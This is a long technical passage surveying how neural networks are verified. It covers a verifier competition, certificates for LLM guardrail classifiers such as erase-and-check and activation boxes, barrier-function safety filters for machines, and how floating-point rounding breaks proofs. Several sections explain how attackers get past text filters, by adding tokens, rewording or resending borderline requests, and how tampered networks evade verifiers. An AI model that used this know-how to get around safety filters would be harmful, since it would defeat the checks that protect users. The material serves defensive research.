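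When researchers first studied these properties of the collision networks, some checks took days and others never finished. In 2026, three verifiers solved all 186 problems with a limit of about two minutes per problem.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 is the largest network in the table, but some of its problems allow only a single pixel to change. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, yet the winner left 38.5% of the transformer problems unsolved. The α,β-CROWN team designed the transformer problem set and removed the easiest problems, so this figure overstates how often the method would fail on ordinary images.

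Another verifier, ACT, reported all 200 transformer properties as proved. Ladner and colleagues caution that this problem set may not reveal unsound verifiers, because its designers had removed most of the cases with counterexamples. ACT also lost points for ten answers on other problem sets, so its perfect score on this one deserves some doubt.

Verifiers have bugs too, and many assume exact arithmetic, which computers only approximate. When two verifiers disagreed in the competition, the organisers accepted a counterexample if they could confirm it, but they had no comparable way to check a claimed proof. One problem set was designed to include counterexamples that are hard to find. The winner lost points on one of these problems, and NeuralSAT, which finished fourth overall, lost points on eight. The runner-up, Vibecheck, lost none in the main track, although its developers had an AI coding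 tool write it in two months. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require verifiers to output proofs that others can check.

Developers can make verification easier by training networks for it. One such network classified 83.5% of small test images correctly. For 66.0% of the images, α,β-CROWN could prove that the answer was right and would stay right under any change of up to 2/255 in each colour value. A network trained for changes of up to 8/255 classified only 57.2% correctly, and the proofs covered 35.5% of the images. Training for larger changes therefore lowers accuracy, and verifying them also takes more computing time.

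### Why text is harder

If every colour value in a photograph changes by 1/255, people still see the same picture, so a small numerical box around the image is a reasonable specification. No box like this works for sentences. Removing the single word "not" from "do not mix these chemicals" reverses its meaning, while a good paraphrase may share almost no words with the original. A language model turns words into lists of numbers, but most points near a sentence's numbers don't correspond to any sentence, and some paraphrases may be far away.

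The sentence classifier in the competition shows one way around this. Its designers took sentences from two datasets, one of people asking whether they are talking to a robot and one of medical questions. They reworded each sentence in several ways, sometimes with a language model, and used another model to convert each version into 30 numbers. Each region was the smallest box containing all the versions of one sentence. The classifier passed for 418 of 1,080 boxes.

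These results are harder to interpret than those for images. A counterexample is a point in the box that may not correspond to any sentence. The proofs also start from the 30 numbers, so they don't cover the much larger model that produced those numbers. A new paraphrase might fall outside the box, where the proofs don't apply.

Proofs that start from the words themselves have to account for the attention layers, which combine information from different words. An attention layer takes a weighted average, with weights that depend on the text and add up to 1. Suppose two words both have the value 1, and their weights are a and 1 − a, with a between 0.2 and 0.8. The average is always 1, but interval bounds are calculated as if the two weights could vary independently, so they give a range from 0.4 to 1.6. If every layer doubled the width of the range, twelve layers would make it 4,096 times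 as wide.

Linear relaxation reduces this problem, but according to *Beyond Red-Teaming*, a May 2026 study of guardrail classifiers, errors still build up across attention layers until the bounds are too loose to be useful. The competition's vision transformers had only two or three layers, and their designers had replaced one standard component to make them easier to verify. Verifying larger models may become feasible. Ladner and colleagues cite a September 2026 preprint, *ZonoGPT*, on extending verification to large GPT models.

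### Certificates for limited edits

Researchers can list the edits an attacker may make instead of defining "same meaning". *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) allows each word to change to any word on a list of similar ones. If ten words each have five alternatives, there are 6^10, or about 60 million, possible versions. To cover all of them at once, the method computes interval bounds by drawing a box around each word's alternatives and passing the boxes through the network. The bounds were tight enough to be useful when the researchers trained the network to keep them tight. *S-GBT* (2026) tries to improve on this approach by also limiting how quickly the classifier's gradients can change as the words change.

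Random smoothing doesn't require looking inside the network. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) makes many copies of a text with randomly replaced words, runs the classifier on each copy, and takes the majority verdict. It can certify that small edits won't change that verdict because a slightly edited text produces many of the same random copies as the original.

Suppose the classifier flags 90% of the random versions of a harmful text. An attacker swaps one word for another whose list of substitutes is 80% the same. If all the substitutes are equally likely, at most 20% of the probability can shift to new versions, so the classifier still flags at least 70% of them. After two such swaps, the overlap is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, and the classifier still flags at least 54%, so the majority verdict can't change. After three swaps, the guaranteed share is only 41% and the certificate no longer holds,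 although the filter might still catch the text.

This method worked with BERT, a text model far too large for most exact verifiers at the time. However, the operator has to estimate the 90% figure by sampling, and even 1,000 runs of the classifier leave an uncertainty of about two percentage points either way. Random substitutions can also change the meaning of a harmless text and cause a false alarm. Ye and colleagues tested their method on film and product reviews, so their results don't show how serious these drawbacks would be in a safety filter.

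*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) describes erase-and-check, a method that applies directly to harmful prompts. It covers attackers who add text to a prompt to hide its purpose. If the attacker can add up to d tokens at the end, the program checks the full prompt and every version with one to d tokens removed from the end. It blocks the prompt if the filter flags any version. One of these versions must be the original prompt, so if the filter would have blocked the original, the program also blocks the longer one.

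The certificate is easy to calculate because the miss rate under any such attack can't exceed the filter's miss rate on the original prompts. With Llama 2, an older Meta language model, as the filter, recall was 92% on 520 harmful prompts. With DistilBERT, a small classifier that Kumar and colleagues trained for the task, it was 100% on 120 prompts. The proof guarantees at least the same recall on attacked versions of these prompts. It doesn't reduce the statistical uncertainty about other harmful prompts, and detecting all 120 is still consistent with a miss rate of up to 2.5%.

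The number of checks depends on where the attacker may add text. If the attacker may add up to d tokens only at the end, the filter needs at most d + 1 checks. If the added tokens may be scattered anywhere, it has to check every version of the prompt with up to d tokens removed. For d = 6, that is about 60,000 versions of a 20-token prompt and about 18 million of a 50-token prompt. In the tests, DistilBERT took 0.01 seconds per prompt without removing any tokens, 4.6 seconds with up to four scattered tokens removed, and 28 seconds with up to six. Checking a random selection of versions is much faster but provides no certificate.

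Every extra check is another chance of a false alarm. If you remove the last word of "How do I kill a Python process?", the question seems to be about killing a snake. If each check had an independent 0.5% chance of a false alarm, 21 checks would wrongly block 10% of harmless prompts. With up to 20 tokens removed from the end, Llama 2 wrongly blocked about 3% of harmless prompts and DistilBERT about 2%. These rates were below 10% because versions of the same prompt tend to get the same verdict, and because Kumar and colleagues trained DistilBERT on shortened harmless prompts. Both are still far above the 0.05% of live traffic that Anthropic's most recent published filter flagged, even though the harmless prompts in this test came from ChatGPT and may have been easier than real ones.

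The certificate also covers only additions. It doesn't cover requests that an attacker translates, rewords or spreads over several messages. These are common ways to get past a filter, so the certificate can't replace adversarial testing.

### Boxes around harmful activations

*Beyond Red-Teaming* starts just before the classifier's last step, which avoids having to define similar sentences or handle attention layers. At that point, the network has turned the whole text into a list of activations x. The last step multiplies these by weights w, adds a constant b, and applies the sigmoid function to the result z. The region is a box around the activations of known harmful prompts.

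Because the sigmoid function always increases, the lowest score in the box is at the lowest z. Each activation contributes its own term to z, so we can find the lowest value of each term separately. If activation i lies between l_i and u_i, then

z_min = Σ min(w_i l_i, w_i u_i) + b.

This result is exact, and the calculation takes one step per activation. The box is certified if the sigmoid of z_min is above the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, z_min must be positive.

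Suppose there are two activations, with w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5, and x₁ ranges from 0.5 to 1. If x₂ ranges from 0 to 0.4, the lowest terms are 2 × 0.5 = 1 and −1 × 0.4 = −0.4, so z_min = 1 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.1. The lowest score is about 0.52, and the box is certified. If x₂ can reach 0.6, z_min falls to −0.1 and the lowest score to about 0.48, so the box is not certified.

The failing box may contain no harmful prompt that the filter misses. Suppose it came from two prompts with activations (0.5, 0) and (1, 0.6). Their z values are 0.5 and 0.9, so the filter catches both easily. The failure is at the corner (0.5, 0.6), which combines the worst coordinate of each prompt and may not match any real text.

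The researchers tried to reduce this empty space by rotating each box to line up with the data. In the two-prompt example, the rotated box would shrink to the line between the prompts, where z never falls below 0.5, so it would be certified. A rotated box can still have many empty corners when there are thousands of prompts and activations. The researchers also tried grouping similar activations and drawing a smaller box around each group.

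The three trained classifiers were based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and the boxes were built from 10,000 harmful examples in ToxiGen. Every configuration failed, both with a threshold that balanced the two kinds of error and with a lower, "pessimistic" threshold that caught all 100 harmful examples in a separate test.

The single boxes were certain to fail because each enclosed all 10,000 examples, including some that the classifier already missed, so the lowest score in each box had to be below the threshold. The lowest scores were 0.070 for BERT, 0.002 for GPT-2 and 0.003 for Llama, while the lowest thresholds were 0.13, 0.15 and 0.80 respectively. The smaller boxes may have left out some of the missed examples as outliers, so they weren't certain to fail, but their failure is hardly surprising.

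The researchers present these misses as confirmation that the failures are real and not caused by empty space in the boxes. The misses do prove that the classifiers are imperfect, but an ordinary test on the same 10,000 examples would have found them and identified the texts responsible. The failing corners can't be turned back into text. Removing the missed examples, rebuilding the boxes and checking them again would have been more informative. A box that passed would then prove something new, and one that failed would raise the question of whether any real prompt comes near the failing corner.

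A certified box might still miss many new harmful prompts. The researchers built single boxes from 9,900 examples and tested them on 100 new harmful ones. The GPT-2 box contained 83%, but the Llama box contained only 23%. Using several smaller boxes raised Llama's figure to 28% at most.

### The Gaussian variant

The researchers also replaced the box with one or more bell curves (Gaussians) fitted to the harmful activations. This gives an estimate of the share of harmful activations that score above the threshold, without requiring every point in a region to pass. If the activations have mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, then z also follows a bell curve, with mean m = w·μ + b and variance s² = wᵀΣw. The share above a threshold τ is

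1 − Φ((ln(τ/(1 − τ)) − m)/s),

where Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve below t. With several curves, the method takes a weighted average.

Suppose the weights are the same as before and the activations average (0.75, 0.2), with standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.3 and no correlation. Then m = 1.5 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.8, and s² = 4 × 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.25, so s = 0.5. At a threshold of 0.5, the estimated coverage is Φ(1.6), or about 95%.

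The table compares the study's estimated coverage with its test results on 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples. The last column is calculated from the study's reported accuracy and recall.

| Classifier and threshold | Gaussian coverage | Measured recall | Over-block rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, balanced | 90% | 85% | 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, both | 80% | 100% | 3% |
| BERT, balanced | 55% | 86% | 6% |
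| GPT-2, pessimistic | 98% | 100% | 83% |
| BERT, pessimistic | 100% | 100% | 59% |

At the balanced threshold, GPT-2 has the highest estimated coverage but the lowest measured recall. BERT's coverage is 31 percentage points below its measured recall, which is too large a gap to be explained by the small sample of 100. Choosing the thresholds on the same 200 examples inflated the measured recall, but probably not by that much. More likely, the activations don't follow the fitted curves well, or the 100 test examples differ from the 10,000 used for the fit.

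For Llama, the curves also leave out correlations between activations, because a full covariance matrix for the 4,096 activations at this point would have more than eight million separate entries, far too many to estimate from 10,000 examples. Leaving out correlations can change the result considerably. In the worked example, a correlation of 0.8 between the two activations would raise the coverage from 95% to over 99.9%.

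BERT can still miss harmful inputs at the pessimistic threshold of 0.13, despite its 100% coverage there. At least one of the 10,000 harmful examples used to fit the curve scored 0.070, which is below the threshold. The threshold also blocked 59% of harmless examples, so it is unusable for ordinary traffic.

Neither method covers the computation before the last step, which in the Llama classifier involves nearly all of the eight billion parameters. If an attacker rewords a prompt so that its activations land outside the box, the certificate doesn't apply, and the proof doesn't limit how easily the attacker can do this. For a linear probe, which has only this last step, the formula covers the whole classifier, but the activations still come from a larger model that nobody has verified.

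The results also provide little evidence about the filters companies use. The researchers trained the three classifiers themselves, for one or two passes through a publicly available safety dataset, and built the boxes from a different dataset of toxic text. The experiments took about four hours of GPU time in total. But the formula would work on any filter with the same kind of last step if the operator gave auditors the weights and activations.

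## Verifying learned filters for physical systems

A proof about a guardrail classifier only has to cover the scores it gives to texts. A proof about a filter for a car or a satellite has to cover the machine's motion as well as the network, because a machine that is safe now may already be moving too fast to stop in time. But the specification is easier to write than it is for text, since engineers can often state the equations of motion and say exactly which states are dangerous.

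### How a barrier function filters actions

Engineers describe a machine by a list of numbers x, its state, which changes according to

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u.

Here ẋ is the rate of change of the state, u is the control, f(x) is how the state would change with zero control, and g(x) is the effect of the control. The filter receives a requested control and picks the closest permitted one that satisfies

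∇b·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(b(x)).

The left side is the rate at which the barrier function b changes as the machine moves, and ∇b is the gradient of b. α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, so b may fall while it is positive but not once it reaches zero. If b starts at zero or above and the condition always holds, b never becomes negative.

For the car approaching a wall, b = −2x₁ − x₂², where −x₁ is the distance to the wall and x₂ is the speed. Suppose that u is the acceleration, which can range from −1 to 1, and that α(b) = b. The condition then becomes

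u ≤ b/(2x₂) − 1.

At eight units from the wall and a speed of 2, b is 12 and the limit is 2, so the driver may accelerate as hard as the car allows. At a speed of 3, b is 7, and the filter cuts a request for full acceleration to about 0.17. At a speed of 4, b is 0 and the filter brakes fully.

In a neural control barrier function, a trained network computes b. A network can fit complicated shapes, which may leave the machine more room to move. *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions* (Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues, 2023) compared a small network with five polynomial barrier functions for an unmanned aircraft avoiding a tree trunk. The network's region was 20% larger than the largest polynomial region.

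### Two properties to prove

A barrier function guarantees safety if it has two properties:

- Every state with b ≥ 0 is safe.
- At every state with b = 0, some permitted control keeps the machine in the region where b ≥ 0.

Both are easy to check for the car. If b ≥ 0, then −2x₁ is at least x₂², so x₁ can't be positive and the car hasn't passed the wall. When b = 0, full braking makes the rate of change of b exactly zero. If the brakes could only slow the car by 0.8 instead of 1, b would fall even under full braking, and no permitted control would keep the car in the region.

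Training doesn't establish either property, because the network learns from a sample of states and may be wrong between them. When Zhang and colleagues stopped the training of two networks early, their verifier found that both regions included unsafe states.

When b is smooth and control is unlimited, a standard test shows whether the machine can stay in the region. The verifier looks for a boundary state where the control has no effect on b (∇b·g = 0) and b is falling (∇b·f < 0). If no such state exists, the machine can always stay inside. But a ReLU network isn't smooth, because it consists of flat pieces that meet at creases and corners, where b has no single slope.

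### A corner that the derivative test misses

Zhang and colleagues give an example with two state variables and unlimited control:

ẋ₁ = x₁ + u, ẋ₂ = −x₁ + 5x₂, b = 1 − |x₁| − |x₂|.

A network with four ReLUs can compute this b exactly. The states within distance 3 of the origin are safe. The region b ≥ 0 is a diamond with corners at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), which lies within that distance, so every state in it is safe.

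On the diamond's upper right edge, b changes at the rate −u − 5x₂, so any u of −5x₂ or less keeps it from falling. On the upper left edge, the rate is u + 2x₁ − 5x₂, so any u of 5x₂ − 2x₁ or more keeps it from falling. The control also affects b on the two lower edges. The derivative test therefore passes wherever the derivative exists.

The two upper edges meet at (0, 1), where the right edge requires u ≤ −5 and the left edge requires u ≥ 5, so no control satisfies both. This corner is the highest point of the diamond, and x₂ rises there at a rate of 5 whatever the control, so the state must leave. From (0, 0.3), with no control, the state leaves the diamond after about 0.24 units of time. Other controls can't keep it inside either, because x₂ rises everywhere in the diamond where x₂ is above 0.2. A tester who checked the slopes at random boundary points would almost certainly miss the corner.

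Zhang and colleagues' condition for corners requires that, for at least one of the pieces meeting there, some control moves the state into that piece, or along its edge, without lowering b. At (0, 1), moving into the right-hand piece requires u ≥ 0, but keeping b from falling there requires u ≤ −5. The left-hand piece requires u ≤ 0 and u ≥ 5. The condition fails for both pieces, so a verifier that uses it will correctly reject the diamond.

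The paper contrasts the diamond with a trained barrier function that it reports as verified for the same system. But the boundary corner it uses as an illustration, at (−0.19, 2.91), can't belong to a valid region for these equations. Whatever the control, x₂ rises at about 14.7 at that point and keeps rising everywhere in the safe disc above x₂ = 0.6, so the state must leave the disc. The published numbers may contain a misprint or describe a different system, but the discrepancy shows why it is worth checking a claimed proof by hand where possible.

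### Checking every piece of the boundary

The exact verifier works in three steps:

1. It divides the possible states into boxes and uses linear relaxation to discard those where b can't be zero.
2. In each remaining box, it uses interval bounds to find which ReLUs could be on or off. Each combination gives one flat piece of b, and the verifier discards the pieces that don't reach the boundary.
3. On each remaining piece, and wherever pieces meet, it searches for a state where no permitted control satisfies the conditions.

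For the diamond, this means checking four edges and four corners. Trained networks have many more pieces to check. In a spacecraft task with six state variables, a network with two ReLU layers of 8 units had 270 pieces, and the verifier took 89 seconds. With layers of 32 units, the network had 207,405 pieces and the verifier took 13,906 seconds, or almost four hours. Verification took 3.3 hours with three state variables and two layers of 64 units, but only about ten minutes with two state variables and two layers of 512 units. The number of state variables therefore affects verification time more than the size of the network does.

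These networks are tiny. The one that took almost four hours has fewer than 3,000 parameters, far fewer than some networks that general verifiers can handle. But a barrier function has to be correct along its whole boundary, not just near particular inputs, and the proof has to include the equations of motion.

Training networks to have fewer pieces along the boundary can reduce the work of verification. *SEEV* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) does this by grouping nearby boundary states and penalising differences in which ReLUs are on. For one spacecraft network, the strongest penalty cut the number of boundary pieces from 6,371 to 627 without shrinking the region. For one small aircraft network, the region shrank by about 6%.

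The SEEV verifier is also faster. It starts from one boundary piece and moves to its neighbours by switching one ReLU at a time, so it avoids listing many combinations that never occur. On each piece, it first tries simple checks, such as whether zero control already keeps b from falling, and skips the harder search if one succeeds. When the verifier finds a counterexample, the training program adds it to the training data and continues. The table shows the times the *SEEV* paper reports for both verifiers.

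| Task | State variables | Hidden layers × units | 2023 verifier | SEEV verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial test system | 2 | 2 × 512 | 631 s | 3.3 s |
| Aircraft avoiding a tree | 3 | 1 × 128 | 207 s | 20.6 s |
| Spacecraft rendezvous | 6 | 2 × 8 | 179 s | 9.8 s |
| Spacecraft rendezvous | 6 | 4 × 8 | 299 s | 60.1 s |
| Linear test system | 8 | 4 × 16 | over 3 hours | 22.4 s |

The system with eight variables is easier than it looks because its equations are linear and it has no control input. The spacecraft is a better test of a filter, but its largest network in the table has only 32 hidden units. Exact verification of networks that don't use ReLU or similar functions remains an open problem.

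### Refuting a bad certificate

If a verifier can't prove that a barrier function works, the function may be wrong or the verifier may be too weak. Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, developed a method that can often settle the question. It assumes a fixed controller, so the equation of motion is simply ẋ = f(x). The machine stays in the region if and only if

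w·f(x) ≥ 0

at every boundary state of every piece that forms part of the boundary, where w is the slope of b on that piece.

Corners need no separate check, because a corner belongs to all the pieces that meet there. At the top of the diamond, for example, any fixed control fails on at least one of the two edges. If ten pieces meet at a point, the 2023 verifier may have to consider 2^10 − 1 = 1,023 combinations, while Ren and colleagues' method checks at most ten pieces.

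An optimisation program first looks for a state where w·f(x) is negative. Any such state refutes the certificate, even if w·f(x) is lower elsewhere. If the program finds none, the solver dReal tries to prove that none exists. When dReal reports that there is no counterexample, the proof is sound. It may also report a possible counterexample that is only a numerical error, in which case the certificate is neither proved nor refuted.

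Ren and colleagues criticise the 2023 verifier because its proofs depend on nonlinear optimisation finding the true minimum. If the optimiser stops too early, it can miss a counterexample and the verifier can approve a false property. SEEV's formal guarantee requires dReal for the optimisation, which avoids this problem.

In tests on 24 trained barrier functions, the new method verified 17 and refuted seven. The 2023 verifier verified five and reached no conclusion on the rest, sometimes because it ran out of memory. Running times for the new method ranged from 3.9 seconds, for two state variables and 32 hidden units, to 8.6 hours, for six state variables and two layers of 12. The seven refutations are a good reason not to rely on training alone, though 24 test problems can't show how often trained barrier functions are wrong in practice.

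The main drawback for safety filters is that the check assumes a fixed controller. Zhang and colleagues found a state where the aircraft's original controller would have made b fall at a rate of 1.30, although zero control would have let it rise slightly. A check of that controller alone rejects the barrier function, but a filter using the same function could correct the control. Engineers could verify the controller and filter together as one fixed system, but they would then have to repeat the check whenever they changed the controller, which a separate filter is supposed to make unnecessary.

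### Checking during operation

Exact verification covers the whole boundary, including states that the machine may never come near. In *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) check only the states the machine could reach soon, which can require far fewer checks. For example, if a grid needs 100 points for each state variable, covering six variables takes 100^6 (a trillion) points, while covering a single path takes about 100.

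At each step, their monitor uses the current state, the equations of motion and the control limits to calculate a region containing every state the machine could reach within a chosen time. If that region contains no unsafe state, the monitor does nothing more until the next step. Otherwise, it finds the boundary b = 0 between the current state and an unsafe one, then checks the boundary pieces within reach. If a piece fails, the monitor raises an alarm and a fallback controller can take over.

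The machine keeps moving while the monitor calculates, so the monitor has to look further ahead than the warning it must give. Suppose it observes the state every 0.1 seconds and has to give five seconds' warning. If each check takes less than 0.1 seconds, the monitor has to look 5.2 seconds ahead, because a verdict may arrive up to 0.1 seconds after the observation and has to remain valid for another 0.1 seconds until the next verdict.

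Henzinger and colleagues tested this monitor on a simulated satellite approaching another, with six state variables and 323 random starting points. Even with a 20-second lookahead, the average check took less than 16 milliseconds. One network, with eight layers of 16 units, was too large for SEEV to verify within two hours. The monitor found errors in that network's barrier function in five of the 323 runs with a four-second lookahead, and in 164 with a 20-second lookahead. An alarm means that the barrier conditions failed somewhere the satellite could have reached, not that it would have hit anything. A longer lookahead gives more time to react but also causes more alarms.

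The proof that the monitor is sound requires every check to finish on time, and an average check time of 16 milliseconds doesn't guarantee that. Checks take longer near the boundary, where there are more pieces to examine and a late alarm is most dangerous. Henzinger and colleagues warn that a fallback may be unable to prevent an accident if the machine is already close to leaving the region.

Their results also suggest that the times in the table are only a rough guide. SEEV took 50 seconds on their own spacecraft network with two layers of 8 units and 253 seconds on the one with four layers, which is four to five times as long as in the SEEV paper.

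### Repair from observed violations

Sometimes engineers can run a machine or a simulator but don't have its equations of motion. Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2025), in *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, address this case by watching the machine, collecting states where something goes wrong, and retraining the controller and barrier function on them. Their monitor estimates the rate of change of b from two successive observations:

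(b(xₙ₊₁) − b(xₙ)) / (tₙ₊₁ − tₙ).

It can therefore flag a state where b is falling too quickly, even if the machine never reaches danger.

They tested the method on a simulated delivery drone flying among 1,024 others. Before repair, the drone spent 93.99% of the time outside the unsafe states. Retraining only on states from runs that became unsafe raised this to 96.61%. Adding violations of the barrier conditions to the retraining data raised it to 99.13%. In a two-minute run, the full improvement would reduce the time in unsafe states from about seven seconds to about one.

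A second monitor predicts how soon a violation may occur. In one setting, it achieved almost the same result as the first monitor (99.06%) but collected only 146 states for retraining, compared with 548. Choosing informative states may therefore matter more than collecting many.

The repaired barrier function is still not a certificate. With the first monitor, b satisfied the condition on its rate of change 90.66% of the time, up from 45.38%, so it still violated the condition about 9% of the time. Yu and colleagues say that their method does not guarantee correctness and could in principle make a controller worse, although it never did in their tests. Exact verification would have been difficult even with the equations, because the barrier function also takes the states of the eight nearest drones as input.

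### When the model or the measurements are wrong

Exact verification and runtime checking both assume that engineers know f and g. Suppose a wet road reduces the car's maximum braking from 1 to 0.8. At eight units from the wall and a speed of 4, the filter calculates that the car can still stop just in time. The car actually needs ten units, so it hits the wall at a speed of about 1.8. The proof is correct, but it applies only to a car whose maximum braking is 1.

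Engineers can allow for this by proving safety for every braking strength from 0.8 to 1. The barrier function becomes b = −1.6x₁ − x₂², and a car travelling at 4 starts full braking at least ten units from the wall. On a dry road, this is two units earlier than necessary. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026) treats such a limit on disturbances as part of the operational design domain. If ice reduces the braking strength to 0.5, the proof no longer applies.

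The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) shows how a general network verifier can also check this kind of condition by letting the disturbance range over a box, as the state does. The extra variables make the region larger, so the check may take longer.

A filter can also learn the disturbance during operation. *Neural Barriers* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2026) considers flying robots that carry unknown loads or encounter wind. Its filter uses a network to estimate the disturbance and conformal prediction to estimate how wrong the network might be. The filter is cautious at first and allows more as data accumulate. The guarantee holds only with a stated probability and depends on assumptions about how smoothly the disturbance and the robot's path change.

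Computers also update the control only at intervals, but the basic theorem requires the barrier condition to hold at every moment. If the car's filter acts every 0.1 units of time, a car travelling at speed 4 moves 0.4 units closer to the wall between updates. A complete proof has to account for that distance.

Errors in measuring the state cause similar problems. Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, note that the standard theory requires exact knowledge of the state, which real machines often lack. One remedy, in *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026), is to shrink the region so that whenever the estimated state is inside the smaller region, the true state is inside the original. Suppose the car's distance estimate can be wrong by 0.5 and its speed estimate by 0.2. At an estimated speed of 4, the filter has to start braking at least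 9.32 units from the wall instead of 8, because the true speed could be 4.2 and the wall could be 0.5 units closer than estimated.

Extra caution doesn't always solve the problem. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026) reports that methods based on a single estimate tend to allow collisions as the error grows. Methods that account for a set of possible states become too conservative when it is unclear which way to steer around an obstacle. If the obstacle could be slightly to the left or right, the two possibilities may require opposite steering, much like the two edges at the top of the diamond.

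The error of a learned perception network is hard to bound. *ATOM-CBF* (2025) describes this error as an unknown function of the true state, and notes that an existing robust method guarantees safety only if the error stays within a fixed bound. Engineers can estimate a bound from test images, but the error may exceed it in an unfamiliar scene. The proof then depends on a statistical claim, as it does for calibrated filters on camera images. If the bound failed for one image in 10,000 and the filter processed ten images per second, it would receive about 3.6 estimates per hour that the proof doesn't cover. Many might be harmless, but they could also occur together, because one confusing scene can affect many images in a row.

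Verifying the filter directly from the image would make this bound unnecessary, but that is far beyond the exact methods. The largest system they were tested on had eight state variables, while even a 64 × 64 greyscale image has 4,096 pixel values. The proof would also need a mathematical description of how every relevant scene appears to the camera, and nobody has one for an ordinary street.

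## Whether the running filter is the one that was checked

Most proofs about trained filters treat the network as exact mathematics, but the running filter adds long lists of rounded numbers in an order chosen to suit the hardware, and that order can change the result. For example, a computer that evaluates 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 from left to right in double precision, a standard number format with 53 binary digits, gets 0 instead of 1. Just above 2^53 the format can only store even numbers, so the computer rounds 2^53 + 1 back to 2^53. If it subtracts first, as in 2^53 − 2^53 + 1, it gets 1.

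### How rounding changes a verdict

Language models often run in bf16, a format with 8 significant binary digits, in which 256 + 1 rounds to 256. Suppose a filter adds 256, 1, −256 and −0.5, converts the sum to a score with a sigmoid, and blocks text that scores 0.5 or more. Adding from left to right gives −0.5, for a score of 0.38, and the text passes. If 256 and −256 cancel first, the sum is 0.5, the score is 0.62, and the filter blocks the text. Most differences are much smaller, because processors usually keep running totals in a more precise format and few real sums cancel this heavily.

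The order of addition changes because a parallel processor splits a long sum into parts, and the split can depend on how many requests it handles together. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a processor can give identical results for identical batches but score the same request differently when the batch size changes. A filter's verdict on a borderline text can therefore depend on how busy the service is.

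These differences build up in long answers because one changed word affects all the words after it. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) cites tests in which the accuracy of bf16 models on competition mathematics varied by up to 9%, and the length of their answers by up to 9,000 tokens, across 12 hardware and batch settings.

Even a classifier, which produces its output in one pass, can give a different result when only the batch size changes. In *Same Text, Different Prediction*, Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026) trained 180 text classifiers and changed one setting at a time. At full precision (32 bits), changing the batch size changed no labels in 226,104 comparisons. In bf16, a 16-bit format, it moved one prediction's probability by 56.7 percentage points.

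Padding had a larger effect on labels. Programs pad short texts so that all the texts in a batch have the same length. Longer padding on the left moves every word to a later position, which matters if the model has learned a separate value for each position. Padding changed about one label in five for classifiers based on GPT-2, but none for those based on BERT or for Qwen3. Qwen3 represents positions differently, so guardrails built on it probably don't have this problem.

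Some systems save computation by rounding values to 8-bit integers, with one scale for the whole batch. A large value in one message then makes the rounding coarser for all the others. In the most sensitive type of classifier, changing the other texts in a batch of 256 changed about 3.7% of labels. In a filter, one user's message could therefore affect whether another user's gets through.

These classifiers sorted reviews, news and emotions, so the rates may not carry over to safety filters. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (2026) found no overall effect of the other requests in the batch on chatbots' refusals, though the test could only detect effects of at least about 4.7 percentage points. The rare changes it found were more often towards unsafe answers. Even rare changes could help an attacker, who can resend the same text. If a filter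 blocks a borderline request 95% of the time and the results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 attempts gets through.

### Proofs about an ideal network

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, argue that a proof about the ideal network does not bound the deployed network's output. Let f(x) be the score the equations give, and r(x, E) the score a computer produces in environment E, which includes the processor, number format, software and order of operations. A verifier proves that f(x) ≥ τ throughout a region, but the filter acts on r(x, E). If the order of operations can vary, r(x, E) is a set of possible scores, and all of them must reach τ.

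Careful verifiers round their lower bounds down and their upper bounds up. This accounts for their own rounding errors but not for those of the deployed network. Suppose a verifier evaluates 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 from left to right in double precision. Every step is exact, so both its bounds are 1. A machine that adds 1 to 2^53 before subtracting gets 0, which is outside those bounds. Szász and colleagues prove that this can happen in any standard floating-point format if the environment may use any order. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic doesn't help, because its bounds would still apply to f rather than to what the deployed network computes.

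To test this, they altered a small network that reads handwritten digits so that its behaviour depended on the environment it ran in. It classified 98.11% of test images correctly in some environments and 0.11% in others. They gave several such networks, with four kinds of alteration, to eight verifiers. MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN caught only the easiest kind. DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono also caught a second kind, which Szász and colleagues put down to luck. All eight missed the other two, including one that depended only on the number format. One of those two never took effect in any environment the researchers tried, but a sound verifier for deployed networks would still have to find it.

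This is a serious problem if an untrusted supplier provides the filter, but it doesn't show that honestly trained networks often misbehave. The evidence on honestly trained networks comes from *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, in which Jia and Rinard (2020) found images that an unaltered network misclassified although a verifier had ruled this out. To find them, they adjusted each image's brightness until the network only just passed the check. A modest safety margin would have excluded such cases, but no margin is enough for a tampered network, because its score can change by any amount.

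### What the remedies cost

Fixed-point arithmetic stores every number with a set number of digits after the point. Adding such numbers is exact in any order unless the total overflows, and only multiplication needs rounding. With 16 binary digits after the point, rounding 1,000 products to the nearest value adds an error of at most 1,000/2^17, or about 0.008. A verifier can allow for this error, although later layers may magnify it.

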